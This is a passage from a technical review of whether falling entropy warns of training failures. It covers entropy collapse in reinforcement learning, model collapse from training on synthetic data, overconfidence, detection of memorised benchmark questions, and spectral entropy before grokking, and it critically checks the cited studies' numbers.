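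Verma's two agents had very different entropy levels, and his suggested floor of 0.10 does not carry over to other studies either. An alarm at that floor could have stopped the Dark Room run whose entropy fell to 0.04 just before its success rate jumped.

A training monitor's documentation page, also titled *Entropy Collapse* but unrelated to the theoretical paper, gives a default threshold ten times higher, at 1.0. The monitor ignores the first 20 steps, warns after entropy has been below the threshold for 25 consecutive steps, and raises a critical alarm after 50. Both of Verma's agents would have triggered it, and so would the Dark Room run at 0.04 if its entropy had stayed below 1.0 long enough. For models that normally run at low entropy, the page recommends watching a few runs to find a baseline and then lowering the threshold. It also claims that cutting the learning rate to a fifth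 of its value almost always rescues a run, but gives no data.

Part of the difference in levels comes from how much of the model's output is in a fixed format. Suppose format tokens, such as the brackets and field names of a tool call, have an entropy of 0.01 nats, and tokens where the model makes a real choice have 0.5. If 80% of an agent's tokens are format tokens, its average is 0.108 nats. If only 20% are, the average is 0.402. The two agents are equally uncertain about their choices, but the first is already close to Verma's floor.

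Measuring entropy relative to its starting value removes this difference but does not prevent false alarms. Entropy fell to 37% of its starting value in Verma's collapsing agent and to 88% in his stable one, so an alarm at 50% would have separated them. But in Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch, entropy fell to 32% of its starting value, and the model still did about as well on mathematics as those in the comparison runs.

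The table compares the proposed rules.

| Source | Signal | Threshold | Lead time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RAGEN) | Spread of rewards | None | 50 steps in two runs, none in a third | Not counted |
| Wang (Dark Room) | Entropy, prediction accuracy and episode length | Entropy has declined; accuracy at least 0.95; length at least 95% of maximum | 13, 53 and 73 steps | 3 of 3 collapses caught; at most 1 false alarm in 11 healthy runs |
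| *Long-MDR* | Entropy and outcome score | Entropy falls while the score stays level; amounts not stated | None before the plateau | Not counted; one rescue |
| Verma | Token entropy | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps | 30 to 100 steps claimed | Not counted |
| *Entropy Collapse* (monitor) | Policy entropy | Below 1.0 for 50 steps | Not stated | Not counted |

The Dark Room rule has the best evidence but is the hardest to apply elsewhere. The two rules based only on entropy can run on almost any training job, though neither has a published error rate.

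### Certainty in an agent that explores

Low entropy can also be the right outcome for an agent that gathers information. Suppose it must identify a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking yes-or-no questions. If each question halves the remaining candidates, it needs at most seven. Its token entropy can be zero because it can choose each question with complete certainty, given the answers so far. An entropy alarm would flag this agent even though its search is about as efficient as possible.

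In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a similar game. Ordinary GRPO gave every question in a game the same advantage, based on the game's total reward. Their method, ECHO, calculated a separate advantage for each turn, mainly from the share of remaining candidates that the turn's question eliminated. The agent trained with ECHO found the number in 45.3% of games, compared with 14.7% for GRPO and 8.0% for the untrained model.

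Nath and colleagues also counted new questions that eliminated no candidates. These made up 39.2% of the GRPO agent's turns, close to the untrained model's 38.6%, but only 18.6% of the ECHO agent's. This count measures stalled exploration more directly than entropy does, because it separates useful confident questions from useless ones. However, it requires an exact list of the remaining candidates, which is available in a game but not in a web search.

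ECHO gives frequent small rewards and divides them by their standard deviation within a group, the same combination that made the Dark Room runs fail. It probably worked here because ECHO rewards eliminating candidates, which brings the agent closer to the answer. The Dark Room runs rewarded predicting the next observation, and an agent can do that perfectly without doing anything useful.

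## Models trained on their own outputs

Reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs within a single run. Outputs can also narrow over a series of runs in which each model is trained on text that the previous one wrote. Each round is a generation, and model collapse is the degradation that builds up over generations. The lead time of a warning is measured in generations, each of which can require a whole training run. Entropy is a natural quantity to monitor because loss of variety is part of the failure, but two preprints reach opposite conclusions about whether it gives any warning.

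### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model exactly copies the frequencies in its training data, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents that the previous one wrote. A kind of document with a true share of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, the model trained on that sample gives it zero probability, and no later generation can bring it back. The chance that it has vanished rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Over the same ten generations, a kind with a share of 30% would typically drift by about five percentage points. A real network gives some probability to text that wasn't in its training data, but it also adds errors of its own.

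Sharpened sampling speeds up the loss of diversity. Sampling at a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the less likely one to 4.2% in one generation, then to 1.1%, 0.16% and 0.01% in the next three, however large the sample. Nucleus sampling, also common, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen level and discards the rest, so a level of 90% would remove the 10% option in the first generation.

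Average entropy hardly changes when only rare cases vanish. If ten kinds of document, each with a 0.1% share, disappeared, the entropy over kinds would fall by less than 0.08 nats. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect synthetic text in training data, cites theoretical work in which collapse cuts off the tail of a distribution instead of shrinking it evenly. It gives this as a reason to measure the tail directly.

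Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named model collapse and gave its best-known demonstration. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model's output loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which the output mixes up concepts and loses most of its variety. After nine generations of training on its own output, one of their language models produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails in response to a prompt about church towers.

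The usual measure of damage is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss on held-out text, so lower is better. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, digitised the published perplexity curves from five of Shumailov and colleagues' runs. Perplexity rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off, so entropy had little time to give an earlier warning in those runs.

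### What keeping real data achieves

Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that kept 10% of the original data in every generation. By Mullett's measure, the initial jump in perplexity was 3.8 times larger without that data than with it.

Including a fixed share of real data in every training set keeps rare kinds of text from disappearing. If that share is 10%, a kind of text that makes up 10% of real data will always make up at least 1% of the training set. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.7, it would settle at about 1.2%, far below its true share.

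Developers can also keep the data from every generation. For the model that copies frequencies exactly, with no sharpening and equal amounts of new data each time, the benefit is large. If each synthetic set replaces the last, the sampling variance of a kind's share after nine generations is about ten times that of a model trained once on real data. If the sets accumulate, it is only 1.55 times as large and never exceeds about 1.64 times, because each new set is a smaller part of the total.

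*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that accumulating real data or keeping its share high enough can mitigate it. Research has since moved towards mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that train on a fixed proportion of fresh real data in each generation, and *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyses the case where real and synthetic data arrive together and accumulate.

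Sources disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better.

These two claims are compatible if they describe different harms. A little real data may stop errors from growing without limit while the synthetic data still prevents further improvement. Definitions of collapse also differ. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. A model can meet that definition while its performance is stable, so an entropy alarm that catches runaway degradation might miss it.

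### Two generations of warning

According to a May 2026 preprint, a model's probability distribution can narrow for several generations while loss, perplexity and accuracy stay steady or improve, a phase it calls silent collapse. The proposed warning signs are falling entropy, internal representations that change less and less between generations, and fewer rare words.

The main experiments used a small transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and measured its average predictive entropy over 2,000 fixed prompts. In five runs, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4, and visible collapse followed at a median of generation 6. A lead time of two generations would be useful because a developer could restore real data before training the next model.

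The result was less favourable when the same experiment was run on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model. This table compares three runs on Wikipedia text: one with no safeguard, one with 10% real data, and one in which a controller reduced the share of synthetic data as entropy fell.

| Generation | No safeguard: entropy (nats) | No safeguard: perplexity | 10% real: entropy (nats) | 10% real: perplexity | Controller: entropy (nats) | Controller: perplexity |
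|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 | 2.80 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 | 2.63 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 | 2.51 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 | 2.56 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 | 2.46 | 21.0 |

An alarm set at half the starting entropy triggers at 1.74 nats. In the run without a safeguard, it triggers at generation 4, when perplexity has already doubled from 25.2 to 50.1, so it gives no advance warning. In the run with 10% real data, it triggers at generation 2, but the model never collapses. Perplexity in that run peaks at 34.0 and ends slightly below its starting value.

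Changing the entropy threshold does not help. To raise an alarm by generation 3 in the first run, the threshold would have to be at least 2.12 nats. That would also raise an alarm in the run with 10% real data, where entropy stayed below that level from generation 2 to 9. Perplexity was no worse as an alarm. It first rose at generation 3 in the failing run, one generation before entropy halved, but it also rose at generation 2 in the run that survived.

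Entropy is more informative when compared with the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. For a well-calibrated model measured on the same text, the two should be about equal, as they were at the start, at 3.48 and 3.43 nats. By generation 2 of the failing run, perplexity was at its best, but entropy had fallen 0.50 nats below the loss. The model seems to have been growing overconfident while its predictions improved, which supports the idea of a hidden phase. The gap still would not be a reliable warning, because it reached 1.8 nats in the run with 10% real data.

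### How the set-up favours entropy

The training schedule probably explains part of the order in which entropy and perplexity changed. In the TinyStories experiments, the planned synthetic share of the training data was 25% in the first generation after the original model, then 50%, 75%, and 100% from generation 4. In the early generations, real data could keep improving the model while sharpened synthetic data lowered its entropy. If GPT-2 followed the same schedule, its perplexity doubled in the first generation trained without real data. Shumailov and colleagues' models, which trained on synthetic data from the first generation, showed no such delay.

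The sampling settings also lower entropy directly. The TinyStories runs used a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling at 90%, so each synthetic set was less varied than text sampled from the same model without those settings.

In an image classification experiment, each network labelled 5,000 pictures for its successor, over 25 generations. The researchers sharpened these labels with a temperature of 0.1, which turns a prediction of 60% against 40% into 98.3% against 1.7%. Entropy fell before accuracy did, consistent with the preprint's prediction, but the set-up made an early fall in entropy nearly certain.

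### The controller and a constant mixture

The controller sets a trust value from the entropy of the previous generation. It divides that entropy by the starting entropy, squares the ratio, and limits the result to between 0.2 and 1. When entropy is at 80% of its starting value, trust is 0.64. Lower trust means less synthetic data in the next training set.

For GPT-2, trust was between 0.52 and 0.57 from generation 4 onwards. If trust multiplies the planned synthetic share, 43% to 48% of the training data in those generations was real. The controlled run's advantage over the run with 10% real data may therefore come from having more than four times as much real data. The preprint presents the method as not needing pristine real data, which is hard to reconcile with a controller that works by cutting the synthetic share.

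A better comparison holds the average share of synthetic data fixed. On TinyStories, the controller used 27% synthetic data on average, and a baseline used 27% in every generation after the first model. None of the five runs with either method collapsed, and both methods ended with an entropy of about 2.10 nats. Entropy alone would not have shown that the baseline's models were better. Their average perplexity was 10.94, compared with 11.91 for the controller's models, a difference much larger than the variation between runs.

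According to the preprint, nobody could have known the right constant share in advance, because it came from the controller's own average. That is a fair defence of adaptive control in general, and a controller might do better when data quality changes over time, which the experiments did not test. A developer who can choose the mixture could simply start with a low synthetic share.

### Whether variety can still recover

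Low entropy in one of these loops could also be harmless convergence. A third work titled *Entropy Collapse*, a preprint from January 2026, therefore counts a loop as collapsed only if entropy is low, one kind of output dominates, and attempts to restore variety usually fail.

In the demonstration, researchers fine-tuned an unnamed language model on its own answers for 50 rounds. In each round the model wrote 1,000 responses, and a program sorted them into 50 groups by meaning. Entropy over the groups fell from about 3.9 to 3.1 nats in the first 15 rounds and to 2.0 by round 25, when the largest group held 55% of responses. The proposed warning sign, a sudden acceleration in entropy change, appeared at round 22. At round 25, the researchers added 200 varied prompts and trained the model once more. They repeated this 20 times and counted three recoveries.

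The definition is sensible, but the test of recovery is too weak to support it. Any change in entropy of more than 0.05 nats within ten rounds counts as recovery, even a further fall. The 15% recovery rate counted as failure because the researchers set the limit at 20%, although they describe 1% to 10% as the typical range. With 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%, so the true rate could easily exceed the limit. The warning came three rounds before the declaration, but after entropy had begun to fall quickly.

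A more direct test in the silent-collapse experiments started from successive checkpoints of one run and trained the model for 400 to 1,600 steps on synthetic text with 0.5%, 2% or 10% real data mixed in. Restoring healthy behaviour took substantially more real data after visible collapse than before it. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that even a short advance warning could save effort.

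### A model with a sudden jump

The theoretical paper that rules out entropy-based warnings, last revised in March 2026 and also a preprint, treats model collapse as one case of a general feedback process. A system has N options, and Pₜ(s) is the probability of option s in round t. The next round's probabilities are

Pₜ₊₁(s) = (1 − β) Pₜ(s)^α / Σᵣ Pₜ(r)^α + β/N

If α is above 1, the first term strengthens options that are already common. This is the same as sampling at temperature 1/α, so a temperature of 0.7 corresponds to an α of 1.43. The second term adds novelty, which makes up a share β of the total and is spread evenly across the options.

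The threshold follows from a small disturbance to the uniform state, where every option has probability 1/N. Raising probabilities to the power α multiplies a small deviation by α, and mixing in the novelty then multiplies it by 1 − β. The deviation therefore dies out if α(1 − β) is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, which puts the threshold at

α = 1/(1 − β)

With 50 options and a β of 0.003, the threshold for α is about 1.00301. When α rises just above it, the system moves from the uniform state, which has an entropy of 3.91 nats, to a state where one option has a probability of about 0.82 and the entropy is 1.18 nats. A tiny increase in α thus lowers the entropy by 2.73 nats. Reducing α slightly does not reverse the drop, an effect called hysteresis.

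The researchers tested the predictions on a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, in 92 combinations of settings with eight runs each. The entropy gap was 2.92 nats, close to the prediction, but the threshold was off by about 15%. Another prediction concerned how long collapse takes just above the threshold, and that estimate rests on four settings. The researchers excluded one setting nearer the threshold because its results varied too much, and settings with stronger feedback because collapse took 2.7 to 4 times longer than predicted. The test shows that a small network can reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but not that training on a mixture of real and synthetic text follows the same rule.

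Two assumptions make that doubtful. The novelty term is uniform noise, but real text is far from uniform. If α is 1, the rule sends the system to a state where all tokens are equally likely, and a language model in that state would write gibberish. If real text replaced the noise, the system would settle at the distribution of real text, and the threshold around the uniform state would no longer apply in general.

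The rule also leaves out sampling error, one of the main causes of model collapse. With an α of 1 and no novelty, the rule's probabilities never change, but a finite sample would still lose rare cases, as in the example of the 1,000 documents.

### A collapsed state below the threshold

The theoretical paper also describes the uniform state as the only attractor, or state the system settles into, below the threshold. Its equation appears to contradict this. Suppose there are 50 options, β is 0.003 and α is 1.002, just under the threshold. If one option has a probability of 0.69 and the other 49 share the rest equally, the favoured option is 109.1 times as likely as each of the others. Raising that ratio to the power 1.002 gives 110.1, which corresponds to a probability of 110.1/(110.1 + 49), or 0.692. Mixing in the novelty then brings the probability back to its starting value of 0.690.

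The exact balance is at about 0.687, and small deviations from it die out, so this is a second stable state. With the other options equal, a system whose top option starts at 3% returns to the uniform state, while one whose top option starts at 10% collapses. The dividing line is near 5%. This agrees with the hysteresis the paper reports, so the error is probably confined to the remark. The error still matters for monitoring, because a large enough disturbance could cause collapse before the system reaches the threshold.

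### Slow recovery as a warning sign

The theoretical paper argues that a sudden jump comes without critical slowing down, the warning signs that precede a gradual transition: slower recovery from disturbances and larger fluctuations. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists a stronger correlation between successive measurements as another sign, and notes that researchers have looked for these signs in ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures.

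The derivation of the threshold suggests the opposite. Each round multiplies a small deviation from the uniform state by α(1 − β), which approaches 1 at the threshold. Deviations therefore shrink more slowly near the threshold, which is critical slowing down, even though the change that follows is abrupt. With a β of 0.003, a small deviation takes about 6 rounds to halve when α is 0.9, 53 when it is 0.99 and 689 when it is 1.002. If small random disturbances arrived every round, the variance of the deviations would be almost 100 times larger when α is 1.002 than when it is 0.9.

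Average entropy would be a poor way to detect it, because near the uniform state entropy depends on the square of the deviations and barely changes while they are small. A developer would instead have to disturb the system and time its recovery, or track its fluctuations over many rounds. Model collapse experiments often last only ten generations, which is too few for either approach.

Critical slowing down has a mixed record as a warning sign in other fields, too. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for honey bee colony collapse. Mullett tested several standard alarms on stock-market disruptions and on simulated film recommendations with a feedback loop. To compare the methods fairly, Mullett required each alarm to go off in 3% to 7% of the healthy cases.

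No alarm met that condition. In the market data, the closest of the alarms that ever went off was based on the correlation between successive measurements. It flagged 5 of 38 calm periods and only 1 of 16 disruptions. An alarm based on permutation entropy, which measures how irregular the order of values in a series is, flagged 14 calm periods and 4 disruptions. The condition was somewhat arbitrary, since it also excluded an alarm on the recommendation data whose false alarm rate was too low, at 1.4%. However, that alarm detected only 11% of collapses.

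Diversity fell before collapse in the recommendation data, but failing cases were only 0.17 standard deviations less diverse than healthy ones. If the values are normally distributed, a randomly chosen failing case would be less diverse than a randomly chosen healthy one about 55% of the time. Mullett did not run the matched test on language models.

### Approaching the threshold and passing it

The two preprints' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The theoretical paper is about whether a system shows signs that it is approaching the threshold, while the silent-collapse experiments test whether an observer can see entropy falling in a system already past it. With no outside data, the threshold is an α of 1, so repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.7 is well beyond it from the start.

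Past the threshold, entropy in the theoretical model can fall visibly before collapse is complete. Suppose α is 1.05, β is 0.003, and one of 50 options starts at 3% with the rest equal. Entropy falls from 3.91 to 3.83 nats in about 30 rounds, then to 2.57 over the next 18. An observer could see the faster second decline, but most of the time to act would already have passed.

A developer who controls the sampling temperature and the share of real data can often foresee this kind of collapse from those settings, without monitoring entropy. An entropy alarm would be more useful when synthetic text enters the training data unnoticed, for instance from the web. *SynthSentry* points out that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for telling whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. The silent-collapse runs do not test an entropy alarm under those conditions, because the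 researchers chose the data mixture in advance.

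## Overfitting and memorisation in supervised training

In supervised training, many passes over the same correctly labelled examples can make a model too certain, even if it never trains on its own outputs. Developers can already detect this overfitting from held-out loss, which is a direct measure and takes little compute. To be useful as an early warning, entropy would have to change before held-out loss does or add information that held-out loss doesn't provide.

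### How accuracy and test loss can rise together

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class it gives the highest probability, while its loss also depends on how much probability it gives the correct class. The table shows three hypothetical checkpoints of a two-class image classifier that is equally confident about every image. Predictive entropy is the entropy of its class probabilities, averaged over the test images.

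| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Predictive entropy (nats) | Test loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Late, overconfident | 92% | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.378 |
| Late, well calibrated | 99% | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Accuracy improves by two points from the early checkpoint to the overconfident one, but the overall loss gets worse because the loss on each mistake rises from 2.30 to 4.61 nats.

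Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can still reduce its training loss by scaling up its scores. This makes it more confident without changing its choices, so it also becomes more confident in its mistakes on test images. Mukhoti and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained an image classifier for 350 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They linked its poor calibration to overfitting of the loss and argue that the usual loss function inherently encourages weights to grow. Label smoothing and confidence penalties counteract this growing confidence by discouraging extreme probabilities.

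Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that networks could overfit the loss without overfitting accuracy, and that overfitting the loss even helped accuracy. Calibration kept improving with stronger regularisation well past the point of best accuracy. An overconfidence alarm could therefore lead a developer to stop training while accuracy was still rising. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the developer needs reliable probabilities or only correct predictions.

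These results come from image classifiers trained on the same pictures many times, so they may not apply to current language models. Pre-training usually repeats most of its text only a few times, and the language model studies mentioned earlier found good calibration at that stage. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the older experiments because the model is trained on the same examples repeatedly.

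### Whether entropy moves before validation loss

If accuracy stays fixed in the two-class example, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy and rises as confidence goes higher. The lowest point of the validation loss therefore marks the start of overconfidence, and a developer can find it without choosing a threshold. Entropy has no such turning point because it falls steadily as confidence rises. An entropy of 0.056 nats is healthy at 99% accuracy but indicates overconfidence at 92%.

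The gap between loss and entropy is more informative than entropy alone. It grew in the GPT-2 runs that collapsed, and it is zero at both well-calibrated checkpoints and 0.322 nats at the overconfident one. But measuring the gap requires labelled data, and a developer who has that can already measure the loss. Entropy alone has an advantage only where labels are scarce, because a developer can compute it on unlabelled inputs.

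The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), citing Guo and colleagues, reports that test loss rises before the network becomes overconfident. If that order is typical, entropy gives no earlier warning than loss. It is unclear whether anyone has compared how early the two signals appear, and how often they give false alarms, on the same runs. Without such a comparison, there is no good reason to prefer predictive entropy to validation loss as a warning of overfitting.

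### Finding memorised test questions

Uniform answers may be more useful for detecting benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer should keep repeating it, even when its outputs are sampled randomly.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) in *Generalization or Memorization*. For each question, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then 50 samples at a temperature of 0.8. Using at most 100 tokens of each answer, CDD measures the edit distance, in tokens, between each sample and the first answer. A sample is a near-copy if this distance is at most 5% of the longest answer's length, which is five edits when that length is 100 tokens. CDD flags the question if more than 1% of samples are near-copies, so one out of 50 is enough.

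The justification is that exact repetition should be rare. If a model gives each token in a particular 100-token answer a probability of 0.95, it has only a 0.6% chance of reproducing that answer. At 0.99 the chance is 37%, so a model with very low token entropy could repeat itself often without having memorised anything.

Dong and colleagues tested CDD on 2,224 cases from four models with about 7 billion parameters each. It classified 71.5% of the programming cases and 70.6% of the mathematics cases correctly, compared with 56.3% and 65.6% for the best alternatives. CDD needs only sampled text, so it also works on models whose probabilities are not public. However, the contaminated cases came from fine-tuned models and the clean ones from models with no fine-tuning, so CDD may have succeeded partly by detecting fine-tuning in general.

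They also applied a stricter version to two releases of ChatGPT. It flagged 24% and 41% of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming test, but only 10% and 11% after the researchers rewrote them. It flagged none of 90 newer problems from a programming contest site. Contamination would produce this pattern, but difficulty could explain part of it. The rewriting included translation into other languages, and ChatGPT solved only 6% to 8% of the newer problems, so low certainty on them would be unsurprising.

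### Contamination that leaves answers varied

In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) found that the method often fails on smaller models. Sela fine-tuned three models with 70 to 410 million parameters on data that contained each leaked question 1, 5 or 10 times. Some runs changed all the weights. Others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The table shows how often two methods correctly told leaked from clean questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the 410-million-parameter model had made three passes over the data. Guessing would score 50%.

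| Fine-tuning | Copies of each leaked question | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 59% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All weights | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All weights | 5 | 51% | 100% |
| All weights | 10 | 96% | 100% |

With the lowest-rank LoRA, the model learned from the leaked questions, but its sampled answers remained varied. Nine splits of the data gave almost the same result, and none of 14 alternative settings for CDD helped. For this model, CDD scored above 55% in only 7 of 27 conditions across three benchmarks, while perplexity did so in 26. Sela chose the CDD threshold that worked best on the evaluation data, so a poorly chosen threshold does not explain the failures.

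Model size probably explains part of the disagreement with Dong and colleagues, since larger models memorise more readily. The tests also differed. Sela compared leaked and clean questions within the same fine-tuned model, which controls for the general effect of fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues mixed cases from several models and training set-ups. Typical perplexity probably varied between these, which may be why perplexity performed no better than chance on their programming cases.

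Sela's results suggest that a model's probabilities change with less exposure to leaked questions than the variety of its answers does. Perplexity could identify some leaked questions after a single copy per pass, while CDD usually needed ten. In the GSM8K runs, CDD was accurate only when the final training loss was below about 0.5, and not always then. Sela compared finished models and did not follow individual runs over time, so the experiments do not measure how much warning either signal would give. But they do not support the idea that answers become uniform before a model's loss on the memorised text falls.

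CDD detects memorisation only after it has happened, and only for questions that someone thinks to test. Detecting it afterwards can still help to correct an inflated score. Dong and colleagues removed duplicate sampled answers and those too similar to the model's most likely answer, then scored the rest. For a model that had trained on the leaked problems 20 times, this lowered pass@1 from 93% to 31%, much closer to the clean model's 22%. To predict memorisation, a developer would have to show that some measurement during training identified the questions a model was about to memorise.

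### Leaked questions in reinforcement learning

Perplexity is less useful for detecting leaked questions if the leak happens during reinforcement learning, because the model has no reference text to copy. Low token entropy isn't a reliable sign either, because it can also occur on questions the model never trained on, as Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*.

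Their method, Self-Critique, instead tests whether a model can change its approach. The model first writes its most likely answer. It then sees that answer and writes another, with an instruction to reason differently. The method records the token entropy at each position in both answers, which gives two sequences of numbers, and calculates how similar they are. The score is

cosine similarity × length of the shorter answer / length of the longer answer

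The cosine similarity is high when the uncertain tokens fall at the same positions in both answers. A high score suggests that the model is stuck on a path that training rewarded.

The researchers added half of each test set to the training data, then tried to identify those questions. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen leaked question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.50 for guessing. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 on another, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 for their version of CDD. If leaked and clean scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.70 means that a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean questions catches only 29% of leaked ones. The method could provide evidence about a whole benchmark, but it is too weak to judge individual questions.

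Two of the four test sets had only 15 leaked and 15 clean questions each. An AUC of 0.72 on a set of that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90. Self-Critique also did worse than a simpler entropy measure on one set of logic puzzles, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.77.

It did worst on GSM8K, which is already in many models' pre-training data. The AUC was 0.59 for a half-billion-parameter model. It rose to 0.88 on the tenth of questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth. Memorisation from pre-training apparently hides the effect of the later leak.

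### A fall in entropy before improvement

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that entropy falls before this improvement. Two of them also wrote the theoretical paper *Entropy Collapse*, which argues against entropy-based warnings of abrupt change.

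In one experiment, a small transformer was trained to add two numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97), using 1,881 of the 9,409 possible pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 500 steps. Test accuracy took an average of 14,360 steps to reach 99%, or about 3,900 passes over the training set at 512 examples per step.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its internal variation. Before its final layer, this network represents each input as a list of d = 128 numbers. The researchers calculated the covariance matrix of these lists over 512 inputs. Its eigenvalues give the amount of variation along each of 128 independent directions. If pₖ is the share of the total variation along direction k, normalised spectral entropy is

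−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d

The normalised entropy is 1 when the variation is equal in every direction and 0 when all of it lies along one direction. In these runs it fell from about 0.78 at the start, equivalent to variation spread equally over 44 directions, to an average of 0.609, equivalent to 19 directions, when test accuracy reached 99%.

In Truong and colleagues' ten runs, entropy at the moment of generalisation averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. They write that entropy fell below 0.609 before generalisation in every run, but entropy was falling steadily, so a run that generalised at 0.654 could not have crossed 0.609 first. The ten-out-of-ten result is for a different rule, a drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, which every run met before generalising, by 1,020 steps on average. That lead time is measured to the point where test accuracy reaches 99%, so someone watching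 test accuracy might have seen it start to climb before then.

A fitted formula forecasts the number of steps remaining before generalisation from the distance between current entropy and 0.609. At an entropy of 0.70, it predicts about 4,700 more steps. Individual forecasts have a 95% margin of about 6,000 steps either way. The headline error of 4% is for the last step before generalisation, when it equals almost 600 steps in an average run.

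The claimed warning of 12,370 steps is measured from the first forecast within 20% of the right answer. A forecast that repeated the average of the other runs would pass that test at step zero for any run close to the average. Truong and colleagues compared seven predictors and found that distance from the entropy threshold did best, but they did not include test loss. Test loss can improve while test accuracy is still at chance, so it might also have given a warning.

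### What the grokking interventions establish

To test whether falling entropy causes generalisation, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's representation into each example's representation during training. All ten runs still generalised, but about 5,000 steps later than without mixing. In a second experiment, they also rescaled the weights to match the overall size of those in the original runs. Of 30 runs, 28 generalised, on average 8,304 steps later than the original runs. This second delay is unlikely to be due to chance, and a difference in the size of the weights cannot explain it.

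The experiments are weaker evidence that entropy was responsible. If the two mixed examples are independent, mixing multiplies the covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so normalised spectral entropy does not change. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only by changing what the network learns, and it could delay generalisation for other reasons. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may alter the gradients and the optimiser's behaviour. They also state that it kept entropy from falling below the threshold. If so, all ten runs generalised without crossing the threshold, which suggests that generalisation does not require crossing it.

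Spectral entropy can also fall below the threshold without test accuracy improving. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, learned its training examples on a similar task with a modulus of 41. Its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

The likely explanation is that spectral entropy measures how many directions a network uses, but not whether they are useful. A network can solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves that repeat every 97 steps. The transformer's main directions of variation increasingly matched such waves as its entropy fell, while the perceptron's never did.

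Results also varied among the tasks that networks can grok. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, entropy averaged 0.655 when the networks generalised, and the sudden-drop rule gave advance notice in only five of ten runs. All these tasks have an exact rule and a small set of possible inputs, and the networks had one layer and trained for thousands of passes through the data. Truong and colleagues did not test language or images. Their results are good evidence that a collapse in internal entropy can accompany learning, but they provide no threshold for training a language model.

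### Weights and activations together

Other researchers look for signs of memorisation in the weights. According to Truong and colleagues, Prakash and Martin (2025) used the eigenvalue distribution of weight matrices to identify a late failure that competing measures did not detect. In this failure, test accuracy collapsed after about 10 million steps while training accuracy remained perfect.

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) multiplied the weight of every connection in a network's final layer by the activation, or signal, entering it. They did this for each image and marked the connections whose products were large. They then calculated how often each connection was marked for each class of images, and used KL divergence to measure how much these patterns differed between classes.

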